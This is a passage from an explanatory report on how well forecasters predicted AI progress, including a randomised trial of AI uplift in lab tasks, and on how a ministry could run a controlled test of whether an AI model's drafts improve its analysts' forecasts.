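| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 researchers) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

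Alexander adds that in summer 2026 the top human and AI superforecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, but AI solved one within months.

Other reviews are more favorable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for a hacking test was 20 points too low. People who expected very fast progress also made mistakes. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI takeoff, although AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* notes that OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's figure.

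Most of these misses come from one trend that moved faster than expected, so they don't count as many separate failures. They do show that skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Forecasters who assume that the world changes slowly do well on most geopolitical questions but badly on a quantity that keeps doubling. Conversely, Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with excellent records on AI's technical progress have done much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. A ministry should therefore judge a forecaster, human or AI, by results on the kind of question it is about to ask.

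### A laboratory trial

In one recent case, forecasters expected too much from AI. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the success rates (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Because the trial was randomised, its results could be used to check forecasts of AI's causal effect.

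| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so the results don't rule out a modest benefit. But they count against the median forecast, which implied about 21 successes with AI. The superforecasters came closest, which suggests general forecasting skill carried over better than knowledge of viruses, though the differences between groups were noisy.

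The forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores were predicting what a model can do, while those who overestimated its help in the laboratory trial were predicting what novices could do with one. The same difference matters when the ministry infers from a forecasting leaderboard that an assistant will improve its analysts' judgment.

Parry and colleagues also linked the trial to a question that may never have a useful answer, the risk of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3% beforehand and 0.2% after forecasters learned the result. A single event can't show whether such a small probability was accurate, but the group could see which checkable result would change their estimate, and by how much.

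### How an organisation could find out for itself

The ministry can test its analysts on its own questions. It should use questions that are still unresolved and lock every forecast before the outcome is known, as Csaszar and colleagues did.

For each question, all ten analysts record an independent first judgment. Five of them, chosen at random, then receive the model's draft. Everyone takes the same extra time and records a second judgment. Without the five who don't see the draft, the ministry couldn't separate the effect of the draft from the effect of thinking twice. Those with the draft shouldn't discuss it with the others until everyone has finished. The five should be redrawn for each question, so that the better analysts aren't all in one group throughout.

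The ban forecast can be scored only once, in a year, so the ministry needs sub-questions that resolve sooner, such as whether the neighbour will publish a draft law by June or whether next month's exports will fall below a stated tonnage. As each question resolves, the ministry averages the forecasts of the five analysts who had the draft, does the same for the five who did not, and compares the Brier scores of the two averages. Scoring each analyst separately would miss the errors that a shared draft spreads.

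The number of questions depends on the smallest gain d worth detecting and on the standard deviation s of the difference between the two scores from question to question. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level,

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{d}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.80\times 0.15}{0.02}\right)^2 = 441$$

So a gain of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.15 needs about 440 questions, or 11 months at 40 a month.

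| Gain in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.03 | 196 |
| 0.02 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 |

The gap between ordinary people and superforecasters on ForecastBench is about 0.04, so a gain of 0.02 would be valuable, but a trial of 30 questions would almost certainly not detect it.

Having both groups answer the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If the ministry instead gave drafts on some questions and not on others, differences in difficulty between questions would add noise. With a standard deviation of 0.25 in the score itself, it would need about 2,450 questions on each side. The questions should also come from many disputes. If each dispute supplied ten questions and their results had a correlation of 0.2, the ministry would need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many, or about 1,230, even with both groups answering the same questions. Several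 ministries could reach that number sooner by pooling their results.

The ministry can use the same log to test transfer directly, by checking whether the draft helps as much on questions that take a year to resolve as on those that take a month, and as much on questions about the neighbour's decisions as on those about customs figures. Each comparison uses only part of the data, so it will detect only large differences.

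When an analysis can't be checked against an outcome, such as an essay on the president's motives, the ministry can ask outside reviewers to rate it without knowing who wrote it or who saw a draft. Someone should first edit all the analyses to the same format and length, since reviewers can mistake polish for knowledge. Two reviewers should separately rate each analysis on specific points, such as whether it names a serious rival explanation, states its assumptions and gets its checkable facts right. They should also rate some analyses whose forecasts have since resolved. If the ones they rate highly don't have better Brier scores, the ministry has little reason to trust their ratings as a guide to accuracy on the other analyses.
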